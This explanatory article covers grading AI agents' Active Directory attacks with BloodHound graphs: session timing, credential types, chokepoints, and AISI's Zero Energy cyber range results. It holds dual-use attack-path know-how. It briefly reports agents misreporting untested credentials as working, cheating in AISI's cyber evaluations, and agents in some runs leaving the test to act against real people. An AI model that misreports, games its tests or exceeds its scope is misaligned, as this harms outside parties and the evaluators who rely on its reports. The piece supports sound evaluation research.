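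BloodHound's legacy documentation estimated that one scan might find only 5% to 15% of the sessions on a network. It also said that when BloodHound finds no path between two nodes, nine times out of ten it needs more session data. The documentation gives no measurements to support either figure, and SpecterOps no longer maintains it. The current equivalent, SpecterOps' *SharpHound Community Edition*, omits the percentage but still recommends collecting sessions repeatedly. An evaluator with administrator rights on all five machines of a GOAD range should find much more than 15% of the sessions.

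Even a complete record of user sessions soon goes out of date, because a user may log off before an attacker reaches the computer. SpecterOps advises attackers to check again later, since people tend to use the same machines.

BloodHound's commercial edition builds this advice into the graph. SpecterOps explains that its HasSession edges represent "patterns of behavior", not sessions active at a given moment. The software removes a group membership edge when a later collection no longer finds the membership, but it keeps a session edge until the session has gone unseen for a set period, three days by default. If Dora logs off and the evaluator collects again an hour later, the edge from WS2 to Dora is still there. A defender should want this, because Dora will probably log on again tomorrow, but an agent with a two-hour limit can't wait that long.

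Logon records from a real organisation support both parts of that description. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Quang Huy Ngo's doctoral thesis, analyses 102 days of records covering 270 users and 338 computers. The records contain 14,249 sessions but only 1,015 distinct pairings of user and computer, so each pairing appeared about 14 times on average. A typical employee's session lasted about eight hours, so the edge is unusable for two-thirds of the day. New pairings kept appearing throughout the period, so even a long record of past sessions would have missed some later pairings.

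### Scripted logons in a range without users

A range usually has no employees, so its designers write scripts that log on as simulated users. For example, *Part 4* of an online GOAD walkthrough describes a bot that acts as the user robb.stark and tries to open a file share. Scripts let the evaluator control when sessions exist. If a script keeps Dora logged on to WS2 for the whole test, the HasSession edge remains valid and direct scoring works well. However, the test is less realistic because the agent never has to find out whether a session still exists or wait for one to start.

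A script that logs on and off at intervals brings back the timing problem. The type of logon matters too. If Dora's script only opens a file on a server, it creates a network logon there, which isn't enough for a usable HasSession edge.

Scheduled tasks can also lead to false session edges. One of SharpHound's methods detects sessions by looking for users' settings loaded in a server's registry, the database where Windows keeps its configuration. Compass Security found that after a server runs a scheduled task as a user, these settings sometimes stay loaded, under conditions it couldn't identify. BloodHound would then draw a session edge for a user who is no longer logged on. SpecterOps now documents a different method for collecting sessions, so the risk depends on the collector's version and settings.

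Restoring the range between runs can also change sessions. A snapshot that includes a machine's memory brings Dora's session back, but after a disk-only snapshot is restored, WS2 restarts with nobody logged on until the script runs. Kerberos tickets last ten hours by default, so the ticket in a week-old memory snapshot has expired, although other credentials in memory may still work. An evaluator who runs SharpHound before taking the snapshot can't assume that the graph matches the range each agent receives.

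### Changes the agent makes

Attack graphs for software flaws usually assume monotonicity, meaning that an attacker who gains access never loses it and no step closes off another. Tung and colleagues use this assumption in AEGIS, where an exploit can only add to what the attacker holds. It makes computation easier and suits a defender, who wants to know the worst an attacker could do. The assumption didn't hold when Tung and colleagues tested OpenHands, which kept losing its command session.

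Attacks on Active Directory work largely by changing the directory, so they also change the graph. Route A in the invented domain, which runs from Ana through Ben to Domain Admins, changes it three times:

1. The agent resets Ben's password. The permission edges stay as they were, but a password hash that Ben left on another computer no longer works for new logons, so a HasSession edge to Ben may fail.
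2. The agent logs on to a computer as Ben. This creates a session, and a new HasSession edge from that computer to Ben.
3. The agent adds Ana's account to Domain Admins. This creates a MemberOf edge from Ana to the group.

After the third step, Ana is one edge from the goal. If the evaluator collected the graph at the end of the run and computed the shortest route from it, the agent's four-edge route would have an excess length of three. The agent would lose points for not taking a shortcut that didn't exist when the run started.

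A graph collected only at the start also misses steps that become possible later. If the agent logs on as Ben to a computer it doesn't yet control and later takes over that computer, the original graph has no edge for using Ben's session there. Changing an object's owner can also open a new step. Thompson notes that Windows then deletes any rules set directly on the object to limit its owner's rights, so an agent with the right to change the owner can gain control that the previous owner lacked.

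The evaluator can represent such changes by extending the earlier model of attack steps. The state *s* now includes the existing edges and credentials as well as the accounts and machines the agent controls. Each step *a* removes the set del(*a*) and adds the set add(*a*), so the new state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). Replaying a finished run is still easy. Deciding whether the goal was reachable becomes harder, because taking one available step may rule out another. The order of steps therefore matters, and the evaluator can no longer keep adding everything the available steps gain until nothing new appears.

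### When Dora logs off

Sessions can change the score even if BloodHound makes no mistake and the agent changes nothing. Suppose Dora logs on to WS2 at 09:00 and logs off at 17:00, leaving no usable credential behind. Two evaluators score the same runs, one with a graph from 10:00 and the other with a graph from 18:00.

| | Graph from 10:00 | Graph from 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | Route B, 3 edges | Route A, 4 edges |
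| Excess length of an agent that takes Route A | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining distance for an agent that stops after taking WS2 | 2 edges, from WS2 | 4 edges, from Ana |

The last row changes most. Without Dora's session, there is no onward path from WS2, so the agent's best account is still Ana's and the agent's remaining distance is the same as at the start.

Which graph is fairer depends on when the agent acted. If the agent reached WS2 at 17:20, found nothing to use, and then succeeded through Ben on Route A, it tried the shortest recorded route and adapted when that failed. The evaluator with the 10:00 graph would count Route A as one edge too long, although it was the only recorded route open at the time. If the agent reached WS2 at 11:00 and completed Route B, the evaluator with the 18:00 graph would give it credit only for reaching WS2, even though the attack succeeded.

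### Graphs that include time

Most research on this problem has come from defenders who want to place decoys, which are fake or monitored machines and accounts that expose an attacker. *Catch Me if You Can* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, 2023) gives an example in which a domain administrator uses one computer regularly and another only when needed. A single collection will usually capture the session on the first computer and miss the one on the second. An attacker who waits on the second computer can bypass every decoy placed on the path through the first.

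Ngo and colleagues tested how much relying on a single snapshot matters, using a synthetic graph with 72 users and 500 computers where each session edge was present half the time at random. The defender had 20 decoys. When the defender placed them using one snapshot, attackers who couldn't recognise decoys succeeded 79.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% under the best plan based on many snapshots. For attackers who could recognise decoys and go around them, the figures were 97.2% and 88.9%. An evaluator who computes reference routes from one snapshot relies on the same partial view, although the experiment doesn't show how much an agent's score would change. Ngo and colleagues also found that real sessions follow working hours and tend to start and end together, so random sessions imitate them poorly.

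The thesis reports a correlation of 0.59 between the attacker's success rate and the number of people logged on, in tests with real logon records and ten decoys. An agent tested at night may therefore face a harder network than one tested in the morning, even if both have the same permissions and starting account.

Using many snapshots still treats each one as a separate network. In *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys*, the same three researchers modelled a single graph whose edges appear and disappear, so an attacker can hold one machine and wait for the next edge. In an example from the thesis, an attacker reaches one computer at time 1, a second at time 2, and a user's account at time 4. The last edge exists only from time 4 to time 6, so a static graph collected at any other time misses the path.

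Let *T*(*e*) be the set of times at which edge *e* works. An agent's route uses edges *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ at times *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₖ, and the evaluator accepts it if every *t*ᵢ is in *T*(*e*ᵢ). The evaluator therefore accepts Route B at 11:00 and rejects it at 18:00.

It also catches an error that repeated session collection can introduce. Suppose a route needs Carl's session on one computer to reach a second computer, and then Erin's session there. Erin logs off at 10:30 and Carl logs on at 11:00. If the evaluator merges two hours of collections into one graph, the graph contains the complete route, but nobody could have followed that route that morning.

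Once time is included, the evaluator has to choose what "shortest" means. For an agent that starts at 17:30, Route B still has the fewest edges but can't be finished until Dora returns at 09:00, more than fifteen hours later. Route A has one more edge but could be finished that evening. The researchers define an earliest-arrival path as the one that reaches its destination soonest, and Route A is better by that measure. In a two-hour test, the evaluator should exclude Route B.

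### Trying the edges before the test

No published study appears to have measured what share of BloodHound's edges fail when someone tries them. SpecterOps describes the ownership errors but doesn't count them. Dos Santos reports that 90.0% to 96.9% of his framework's findings were correct, depending on the model, but those findings are agents' claims about GOAD, not BloodHound's edges. In one run on Opus 4.8, the only false finding came from misreading how far a write permission extended, so agents can make mistakes about permissions too.

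An evaluator can estimate the error rate on a particular range by trying a random sample of edges. If *n* edges all work, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of the total fail, so 60 successes would put the rate below roughly 5%. Even at 5%, a route of four edges would break about 19% of the time if failures were independent. In practice, failures come in groups. The setting Thompson describes could invalidate ownership edges on many computers at once without affecting any group memberships, so the sample should include each type of edge that the reference routes use.

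Running every reference route from the foothold is more thorough than trying each edge once, because it tests the firewalls between the actual machines, the endpoint protection and the account restrictions together. It is also slow, because real attack steps take minutes, as Tung and colleagues point out. Suppose a range has 200 reference routes, each with four actions that take three minutes apiece, and restoring the machines after each test takes ten minutes. Running all the routes would take about 73 hours. If the routes use 60 distinct edges that require an action, trying each edge once would take 13 hours.

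An edge that works alone may fail as part of a route. An evaluator could follow AEGIS and test edges separately first, then run only the shortest routes in full.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether success was possible can run fewer tests. One working route is enough to prove that it was. To prove that every recorded route was closed, the evaluator needs to find at least one failed edge on each. In the invented domain, it would be enough for the reset of Ben's password and the theft of Dora's credential to fail. A chapter of Ngo's thesis covers how to choose the next edge to query in order to find, in as few queries as possible, either a working route or a set of failed edges that blocks every route.

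### Collecting again during the run

Testing routes in advance doesn't solve the timing problem, because a route that worked on Monday may be closed on Tuesday. Running SharpHound every hour during the test would narrow the gap but could still miss a 20-minute session. The hourly runs could also disturb the test, because the collector needs a privileged account that connects to every computer, including those the agent controls. The agent might be able to exploit one of those connections. The extra traffic may also set off alarms that have nothing to do with the agent.

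For sessions, the evaluator can use the machines' own logs instead. Ngo and colleagues note that Windows records when each session starts and ends, so the evaluator can work out after the run when Dora's edge was valid, without contacting WS2 during the run. For permissions, the directory's change records can show when the agent altered one. The evaluator would need to turn on the relevant logging before the run and copy the logs somewhere the agent can't delete them.

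A logon record shows only that Dora had a session, not that she left a usable credential. Some credentials may disappear before she logs off or remain afterwards. The evaluator has to test whether a usable credential is on WS2 with the same endpoint protection the agent will face, and test again if the protection changes.

The evaluator can then check each hop against the graph as it stood when the agent took it. To measure excess length, it should compare the agent's path with routes that were open during the run and didn't depend on the agent's own changes. If the agent added Ana to Domain Admins, for example, it would get credit for that step, but the new MemberOf edge wouldn't shorten the route used for comparison.

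## Successful routes that no reference contains

A reference graph or a list of expert-written steps is useful only if someone knew a route to the goal before the agent started. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a range with no known route, where two OpenAI models reached the goal in every run they completed.

### The Zero Energy range

The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has "no deliberately planted route to compromise" (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

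Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which draws on AISI's technical report, describes a range with three separate Active Directory forests for corporate work, management and research. An attacker who takes over the office computers doesn't automatically control the research systems. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, endpoint protection, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Signing blocks many of the relay attacks that BloodHound has modelled since 2025.

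Each agent started without a domain account, on an attacking machine that could connect to the network. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account, which would give it control of the domain's Windows systems. AISI stated the goal and gave no hints. A run succeeded if the agent supplied the correct hash, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report.

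| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate to 92%, so leaving it out changes little. The small number of runs matters more, because even the 95% confidence intervals that assume independent runs extend down to about 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra.

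GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its slowest run on the same range took nearly 59 hours, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. That is about eleven times as long, a difference readers can't see when only one time is reported.

When the models met a hardened service, they formed hypotheses about its behaviour and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

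### Limits of the result

The agents had wider access than AISI intended. An error in the range's router let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and domain controllers without first taking over any machine exposed to the outside. The agents still had no credentials, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes a statement in which AISI acknowledges that they began from a position of "assumed compromise".

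AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public uses. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects certain credentials even from the machine's administrators, because it worked badly on nested virtual machines. The systems had no updates from September 2026 onwards. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attacks.

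Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The results support the narrower conclusion that both Astra models, starting with access to internal services but no account, repeatedly completed an attack that the range's builders had not planned.

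### How the three views would score these runs

The coverage of Zero Energy does not mention a BloodHound graph of the range. Such a graph would probably have shown no complete route, but this is an inference that AISI's technical report might confirm or refute. TecnoAndroid reports that the experts had found no complete route, and SpecterOps, which maintains BloodHound and helped build the range, could easily have searched for one. The agents also started without an account, so a path search would have had no node to start from.

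The graph would still have contained the ordinary administrative relationships in each forest. Every domain has administrators, so some accounts and machines would have had recorded paths to control of the research domain. An agent that compromised one of them could have followed recorded edges for the rest of the attack. The graph might therefore have been missing one difficult step or almost the whole route.

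If the inference is right, hop-by-hop scoring fails completely. There is no shortest distance *d*(*s*, *t*) to compare with an agent's route, so excess length is undefined. Each successful route breaks at the first hop, so the 23 successful runs get the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. An evaluator who used the graph to check whether success was possible would have concluded that it wasn't.

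Measuring the remaining distance to the goal would correct part of the score. An agent that holds the research domain's Administrator account has reached the goal, so its remaining distance is zero whatever route it took. But the evaluator would need evidence from the range that the agent holds the account, and would be scoring the outcome rather than the route.

Adding edges to the graph beforehand covers only the steps that someone has thought of. An ordinary scan from the attacking machine might have missed the router error, because the agents got through by forging the source of their connections. A catalogue of published exploits also wouldn't contain a technique that a model worked out during the run.

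After the first success, the evaluator can add the steps that worked to the graph as new edges and rescore the failed runs, as it could with a list of expert-written steps. But the new edges would all come from routes that the Astra models found, so the partial scores would favour models that attack in the same way.

Outcome scoring works unchanged when an agent takes an unlisted route. AISI could check the hash without knowing how the agent obtained it. The results clearly separate the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't show whether a failed run never gained an account or stalled just before the goal. The designers could have defined intermediate outcomes, such as control of any account or of the management forest, but a successful agent might have bypassed some of them.

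Evaluators can also compare successful agents by time and cost when there is no reference route. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost were 36% and 39% of GPT-6 Astra's. Time depends partly on how fast the models run, and cost partly on what OpenAI charges, so neither measures route quality as directly as a count of actions would.

If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it couldn't have told whether the model failed because it missed a route or because the network had none. The successful Astra runs proved that the network had at least one, provided that AISI set up the range the same way for all three models.

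### A verdict with three values

An evaluator can keep the graph without letting it overrule a real success. For each step an agent claims, the evaluator first checks whether evidence from the range confirms it, and then whether the reference contains it. This gives three possible verdicts:

- on the reference, if the evidence confirms the step and the reference has an edge for it
- off the reference but confirmed, if the evidence confirms the step and the reference has no edge for it
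- claimed but unsupported, if the evidence doesn't confirm the step, even if the reference has an edge for it

Let *E* be the set of steps in the reference and *K* the set of steps that the evidence confirms. A claimed step *x* is confirmed and in the reference if *x* ∈ *K* ∩ *E*, confirmed but not in the reference if *x* ∈ *K* \ *E*, and unsupported if *x* ∉ *K*. Checking *K* first stops an agent from getting credit for a route it copied from BloodHound but did not carry out.

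Ariadne also accepts some steps that have no edge, but it bases this on labels in its database rather than evidence from a live range.

Route C in the invented domain, for example, runs from Ana through svc-sql to Domain Admins. To confirm the first hop, the evaluator checks that svc-sql's password works and looks in the domain controller's log for Ana's request for a ticket to svc-sql. The agent cracks the password on its own machine, so the evidence of cracking is in that machine's files and command output. The second hop is a group membership, so control of svc-sql is enough to confirm it.

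Using BloodHound's default graph as the reference, three versions of Route C get these verdicts:

| What happens in the run | Ana to svc-sql | svc-sql to Domain Admins |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cracks the password and logs on as svc-sql | Off the reference but confirmed | On the reference |
| The agent obtains the ticket, fails to crack it, and reports that it controls svc-sql | Claimed but unsupported | Claimed but unsupported |
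| The agent logs on as svc-sql and reports cracking the password, but never requested a ticket | Control confirmed, claimed method unsupported | On the reference |

In the second version, svc-sql does belong to Domain Admins, but the agent can't use the membership without access to the account. Dos Santos found this kind of error when Claude models reported untested credentials as working.

In the third version, the agent may have guessed the password, found it in a file, or remembered it from a published walkthrough. It controls the account in each case, but an evaluator who wants to know whether it can crack service passwords still can't tell. Evaluators therefore have to judge what the agent gained separately from how it says it gained it.

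If the evaluator had added an edge from Domain Users to svc-sql before the test, the first hop in the first version would be on the reference, and nothing else in the table would change. Two evaluators who disagree about how weak a password must be to justify an edge would label the step differently, but they would agree that the agent took over the account.

Publishing the number of steps under each verdict is better than combining them into one total. A large share of confirmed steps off the reference suggests that the reference covers the range poorly, while a large share of unsupported steps suggests that the agent's reports are unreliable. Counting both as "invalid hops" would hide this difference.

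An unsupported claim may still be true. A new technique may leave no entry in the logs the evaluator chose to keep, or the agent may have deleted the evidence. If a step is unclear, the evaluator can restore the range to its state just before the step, repeat the agent's commands, and check whether they give the same access. Replaying the step is especially useful for attacks like those on Zero Energy, where the agents built their own tools and the evaluator may not recognise the method from a log.

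### When an unlisted route is a fault in the range

A confirmed step can still be a poor reason to give an agent credit. Suppose the engineer who built the invented domain left Dora's password in a setup script on the agent's own machine. An agent that reads the script and logs on as Dora has taken over the domain, and a grader can confirm this from the logs. But the run shows very little about whether the agent can attack a network, because it relied on a file the engineer forgot to delete.

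The hash in Zero Energy is limited evidence in the same way. It is a 128-bit number, so an agent couldn't have guessed it, but a correct hash doesn't show where the agent got it. Evaluators have reason to check, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

An evaluator can decide whether a step counts by asking whether it would work on the kind of network the range represents. A step that uses a reused password or an overlooked permission usually counts, because companies make those mistakes too and finding them is part of an attacker's job. A step that uses a password left over from building the range usually doesn't count, and neither does one that relies on access to the scoring program or the software that runs the virtual machines. This test is a better guide than the designer's intent, because every successful route is unintended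 on a range with no planted route.

The router error in Zero Energy shows that a realistic route can still skip part of what a test is meant to measure. Real companies misconfigure routers, AISI's review had missed the mistake, and noticing that forged connections would get through took real attacking skill. But the error let the agents skip the first stage, where they were supposed to break in through the exposed machines. The runs are therefore weak evidence about getting into a network like this from outside, though much better evidence about taking it over from inside.

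AISI treated the error as a fault in the range and kept the results, describing the starting position as more favourable than it had planned. According to Mathur, AISI will strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test agents from two positions, one outside and one inside.

A route may also succeed only because a defence is disabled. If an agent used a credential that Credential Guard would have protected, the step worked in Zero Energy but might fail in a company that uses the feature. A step that exploits a software flaw might likewise fail where a later update has fixed it. An evaluator can record the settings and software versions that each unlisted step needs, so that readers can judge which networks the result applies to.

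The most direct way to find out whether a fault mattered is to fix it and run the agent again. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at its median cost would come to about $2,000 in model usage, excluding the machines that host the range. If the agent still succeeds, the original result didn't depend on the fault. If it fails every time, the fault probably made the difference, though a few failures could be chance. The evaluator has to leave everything else unchanged and make sure the agent has no notes from earlier runs.

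Some routes deserve no credit even if they work. In 10 of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents left the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which made this impossible, but an evaluator also needs rules for anything else an agent can reach outside the simulated network.

Evaluators should write those rules before the first run. After an agent succeeds, the range's designer may be tempted to call the winning route a fault, and the agent's developer has just as much reason to call it a success. If evaluators exclude a run, they can publish the rule it broke and a general description of the route so that readers can judge whether the exclusion was fair.

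## Judging which credential to use and where to move next

Partway through an attack, an agent usually holds several accounts and machines and could go in several directions from each. An evaluator could use the BloodHound graph to grade how sensible these choices are, as well as to check routes, because the graph gives a distance from every node to Domain Admins. How useful the grades are depends on what the distance counts and whether the agent can look it up.

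### Credit for getting closer

Let *d*(*v*) be the number of edges on the shortest path from node *v* to Domain Admins, or infinity if there is no path. If an agent controls a set *S* of accounts and machines, its remaining distance *D*(*S*) is the smallest *d*(*v*) for any node in *S*. A move that expands *S* to *S*′ earns *D*(*S*) − *D*(*S*′).

In the invented domain, while Dora is logged on to WS2, Ana is three edges from Domain Admins; WS2 and Ben are each two edges away, and Dora is one. The agent starts with only Ana's account, so its remaining distance is 3. Either taking over WS2 or resetting Ben's password lowers it to 2 and earns one point.

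Giving the two moves equal credit leaves out their different side effects. For example, a tester working for a client might need permission to lock Ben out of his account. An evaluator who cares about these side effects has to score them separately.

To grade a choice, the evaluator also needs to know the agent's other options. The regret of a move is the credit for the best available move minus the credit for the one the agent made. Suppose Ana's helpdesk rights also cover a trainee whose account has no path to the goal. Resetting the trainee's password earns no credit and has a regret of 1, while the two useful first moves have a regret of 0. Regret therefore distinguishes moves that bring the agent closer to the goal from moves that don't, which a count of compromised accounts can't do.

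The credits for a whole run add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Every agent that gets from Ana to Domain Admins therefore earns three points, whether it made three moves or thirty. The evaluator also has to report the number of moves to show how efficient each agent was.

Some useful moves don't raise an agent's score. Listing the files on a share gives the agent no new node, even if it finds a password there that it uses later. An agent that has taken over WS2 and then resets Ben's password gets no credit for Ben, because its remaining distance was already 2. The reset is still useful because it gives the agent a second way forward if Dora logs off.

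The score for the same attack also depends on whether the evaluator counts groups as controlled nodes. Ben belongs to Identity Team, which is one edge from Domain Admins. If *S* includes the groups whose rights the agent has, resetting Ben's password lowers the distance from 3 to 1 and earns two points, twice as many as taking over WS2.

### Counting actions instead of edges

Counting actions removes that ambiguity. The evaluator gives each MemberOf edge a weight of 0 and every other edge a weight of 1, then finds the path with the lowest total weight instead of the one with the fewest edges. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for weighted paths, does this quickly even on a large graph.

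| Node | Edges to Domain Admins | Actions to Domain Admins |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 |
| WS2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Dora | 1 | 0 |

Routes A and B now both take two actions. Route A looked longer because it includes two group memberships and Route B includes one. An agent that takes Route A no longer has an excess length of 1, and it no longer matters whether the evaluator counts groups in *S*. The evaluator can give a higher weight to edges that need more than one action, such as WriteOwner.

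The gap between edges and actions can be larger on a richer graph. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) models an attack on a GOAD-like network in which the attacker captures a logon, cracks the password, obtains a certificate as an administrator, logs on with it, and copies password data from the domain. The attacker takes five actions, but the path has seven edges because it continues through the stolen hash and an administrator account to control of the forest. The abstract calls it an eight-hop path, apparently because it has eight nodes. A published path length should therefore be labeled as a count of actions, edges, or nodes.

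Counting actions still treats them as equal, though cracking a password might take days and resetting one takes seconds. Suppose the evaluator adds an edge for Route C, where any member of Domain Users can try to crack the password of svc-sql. Both memberships on that route count as zero actions, so Ana is now one action from Domain Admins. Taking over WS2 or resetting Ben's password no longer reduces the distance. Each move that earned a point before now earns nothing and has a regret of 1, even though it doesn't use the new edge.

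SpecterOps, which maintains BloodHound, doesn't treat the shortest path as the best one either. In a post about the company's work with OpenAI, chief technology officer Jared Atkinson argues that adversaries take "the path that works", which depends on the credentials they can get and the systems that defenders monitor (SpecterOps, 2026). He says a model that reasons only from the graph's structure will rank paths differently from one that reasons as attackers do. SpecterOps sells help with that ranking, but the argument applies equally to grading an agent.

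An evaluator can make the edge weights more realistic by basing them on results from test runs. If an edge works with probability *p* and failures are independent, a weight of −log *p* makes the path with the lowest total weight the one most likely to succeed. Suppose trials show that both actions on Route A work 95% of the time. On Route B, taking over WS2 also works 95% of the time, but finding a usable credential for Dora works only 60% of the time. Route A then succeeds about 90% of the time and Route B 57%, so Route A has the lower total weight. The chance of being noticed would need a separate weight.

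### What one node per account hides

BloodHound has one node for each account, and a path search treats the agent as either controlling that node or not. But an agent holds a particular credential, and credentials for the same account differ in how long they last and what they give access to.

| Credential | How long it usually works | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Until someone changes it or it expires | Most services that accept the account |
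| Password hash | Until someone changes the password | Services that accept a logon based on the hash |
| Ticket-granting ticket | Ten hours by default, unless renewed | Services that accept Kerberos |
| Service ticket | Up to ten hours by default | One service |
| Logon certificate | Often a year or more, unless revoked | Tickets for the account, even after a password change |

These differences can reverse the grade for a choice. Suppose an agent on WS2 holds three credentials: Ana's password, Ben's password hash, and a service ticket that Dora's session obtained for a file server. The ticket expires in forty minutes. By the action count, Ana is two actions from Domain Admins, Ben is one, and Dora is zero. If the evaluator counts Dora's account as controlled, it will treat the attack as finished and any further move as wasted.

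But the ticket works only for the file server. It won't let the agent act as Dora on a domain controller, so the agent can't use it to change the membership of Domain Admins. If the domain controller accepts Ben's hash, the agent is better off acting as Ben. The evaluator would mark that choice as a mistake. It would also give full credit for reaching the goal to an agent that held the ticket and did nothing more.

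To avoid this, the evaluator can record each credential separately from the account it belongs to. Let *x*(*c*) be the time at which credential *c* expires and *W*(*c*) the set of services that accept it. An agent can act as an account at time *t* only if it holds a credential *c* for that account, *t* is earlier than *x*(*c*), and the service it needs is in *W*(*c*). Dora's ticket then supports only a move to the file server. The expiry time handles tickets the way the record of logon times handles expired sessions.

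The graph in *Thinking in Graphs* has separate node types for credentials and identities, with an edge from a credential to the identity it authenticates. Each attack step has edges to the credentials it requires and the ones it produces, so an agent can record that it has a hash but not the password. But dos Santos leaves edges with times for future work, so an evaluator would have to add them to represent Dora's expiring ticket.

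The extra detail means more work for the evaluator. SharpHound collects accounts and sessions, not an inventory of usable credentials, so the evaluator has to record which credentials the agent obtains during the run and find out which services accept each form. Some domains block hash-based logons for their most privileged accounts, so a hash that works for Ben might not work for Dora.

Local accounts are also a problem because they aren't in the directory, so the evaluator has no account there from which to measure the distance. Suppose Ana's own computer and WS2 share a local administrator password. Extracting it earns no credit, since the agent gains no new node in the graph. The agent gets credit one move later, when it uses the password to take over WS2. If it runs out of time before then, it gets no credit for extracting the password, even though that was the most important step.

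### Equally short routes and chokepoints

The invented domain has three routes, but Atkinson says a large organisation may have billions of attack paths. Many of them differ only in which of several similar machines the attacker uses. Suppose Ana administers 40 workstations in a larger network. Five server administrators have sessions on each workstation, and all five administer the server SRV1, where Dora, a domain administrator, is logged on. An attacker can choose any workstation and any server administrator, so there are 40 × 5 = 200 shortest routes from Ana to Domain Admins. Another layer with ten interchangeable machines would raise the number to 2,000.

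An evaluator who compares the agent's route with a single listed solution would penalise the agent for choosing workstation 17 instead of workstation 3. Distance-based credit avoids that mistake because all 40 workstations are equally far from the goal. But it also rewards the agent for taking over a workstation, which is easy with Ana's rights and is weak evidence of how the agent would handle the rest of the attack.

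Some evaluators would therefore score whether the agent reaches a chokepoint, a node that many routes share. Let σ(*u*, *v*) be the number of shortest paths from *u* to *v*. For foothold *s* and goal *t*, the share of shortest routes that pass through a node *v* on at least one of them is

σ(*s*, *v*) × σ(*v*, *t*) / σ(*s*, *t*).

Each workstation lies on 1 × 5 / 200 = 2.5% of the routes, and each server administrator lies on 40 × 1 / 200 = 20%. SRV1 lies on every route. An agent that controls SRV1 has passed the part of the network where its choices were interchangeable, so it gets the same score whichever workstation it used. The evaluator can calculate these shares without listing the routes, because the number of shortest paths to a node is the sum of the counts for the nodes just before it.

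Defenders already use chokepoints to decide what to fix. According to Techzine's *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta, GitHub, and Mac environments*, SpecterOps says that fixing one critical weakness blocks more than 17,000 attack paths on average for its customers. The company's figure doesn't show how many of those paths were equally short, but it suggests that many paths can depend on relatively few weak points.

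An attacker can sometimes avoid a chokepoint that lies on the shortest routes. In the original invented domain, WS2 lies on the only shortest route, Route B, if the evaluator counts edges. If the evaluator counts actions, Routes A and B tie, and WS2 lies on half of the shortest routes. An agent that goes through Ben never touches WS2. A stricter rule would accept a node only if removing it cuts off every route to the goal, which the evaluator can check by deleting the node from a copy of the graph and searching again. WS2, Ben and Dora all fail that test, and a range like GOAD, with many planted routes, may have no useful node that passes it.

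Chokepoints near the start are equally unhelpful. If every route begins with a right held by Domain Users, that group is on every route, but any agent with an ordinary account is already a member. The evaluator should count only nodes that the agent doesn't control at the start.

Betweenness centrality, the usual measure of a chokepoint, can also mislead because it adds up a node's share of the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, including pairs unrelated to the foothold or the goal. When dos Santos calculated it for the GOAD-like graph, the certificate logon ranked first with 54.5 and the copying of password data second with 50.0. He recommends strengthening those two points first. But these are the fourth and fifth nodes on the eight-node path, and in a plain chain of eight nodes the fourth and fifth always have the highest betweenness. The ranking may therefore reflect their position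 in the middle of the chain as much as their importance for security.

Choosing the milestones by hand avoids the calculation. Help Net Security's *Novee infrastructure pentesting maps whether an attacker can reach your crown jewels* (2026) describes a commercial testing agent that works this way. Customers name the assets they most want to protect, such as domain controllers and important databases, and the product marks each on a network graph as reached or not reached. An evaluator could name SRV1 in the same way, but would then be relying on the designer's view of what matters.

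### When the agent has the same graph

High scores on all these measures are easier to get if the agent can see the distances. An agent that runs SharpHound, loads the results into BloodHound and asks for the shortest path to Domain Admins is solving the same problem as the scoring program. If the two graphs match, each move it completes along that path has a regret of 0. The score then measures whether the agent can carry out BloodHound's plan, and is weak evidence of whether the agent could have planned the path itself.

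Agents can already use BloodHound. Matthew Nickerson, the SpecterOps consultant who developed the connection between language models and BloodHound, describes a lab test in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran a BloodHound collection. At the time, the connection only let models read the graph, so Codex couldn't upload the data for analysis. Nickerson has since added an upload tool and intends an analyst to approve each upload. Another of the connection's 13 tools returns shortest paths. In July, SpecterOps (2026) announced BloodHound Hunter, which connects customers' own agents to the commercial edition for defensive work.

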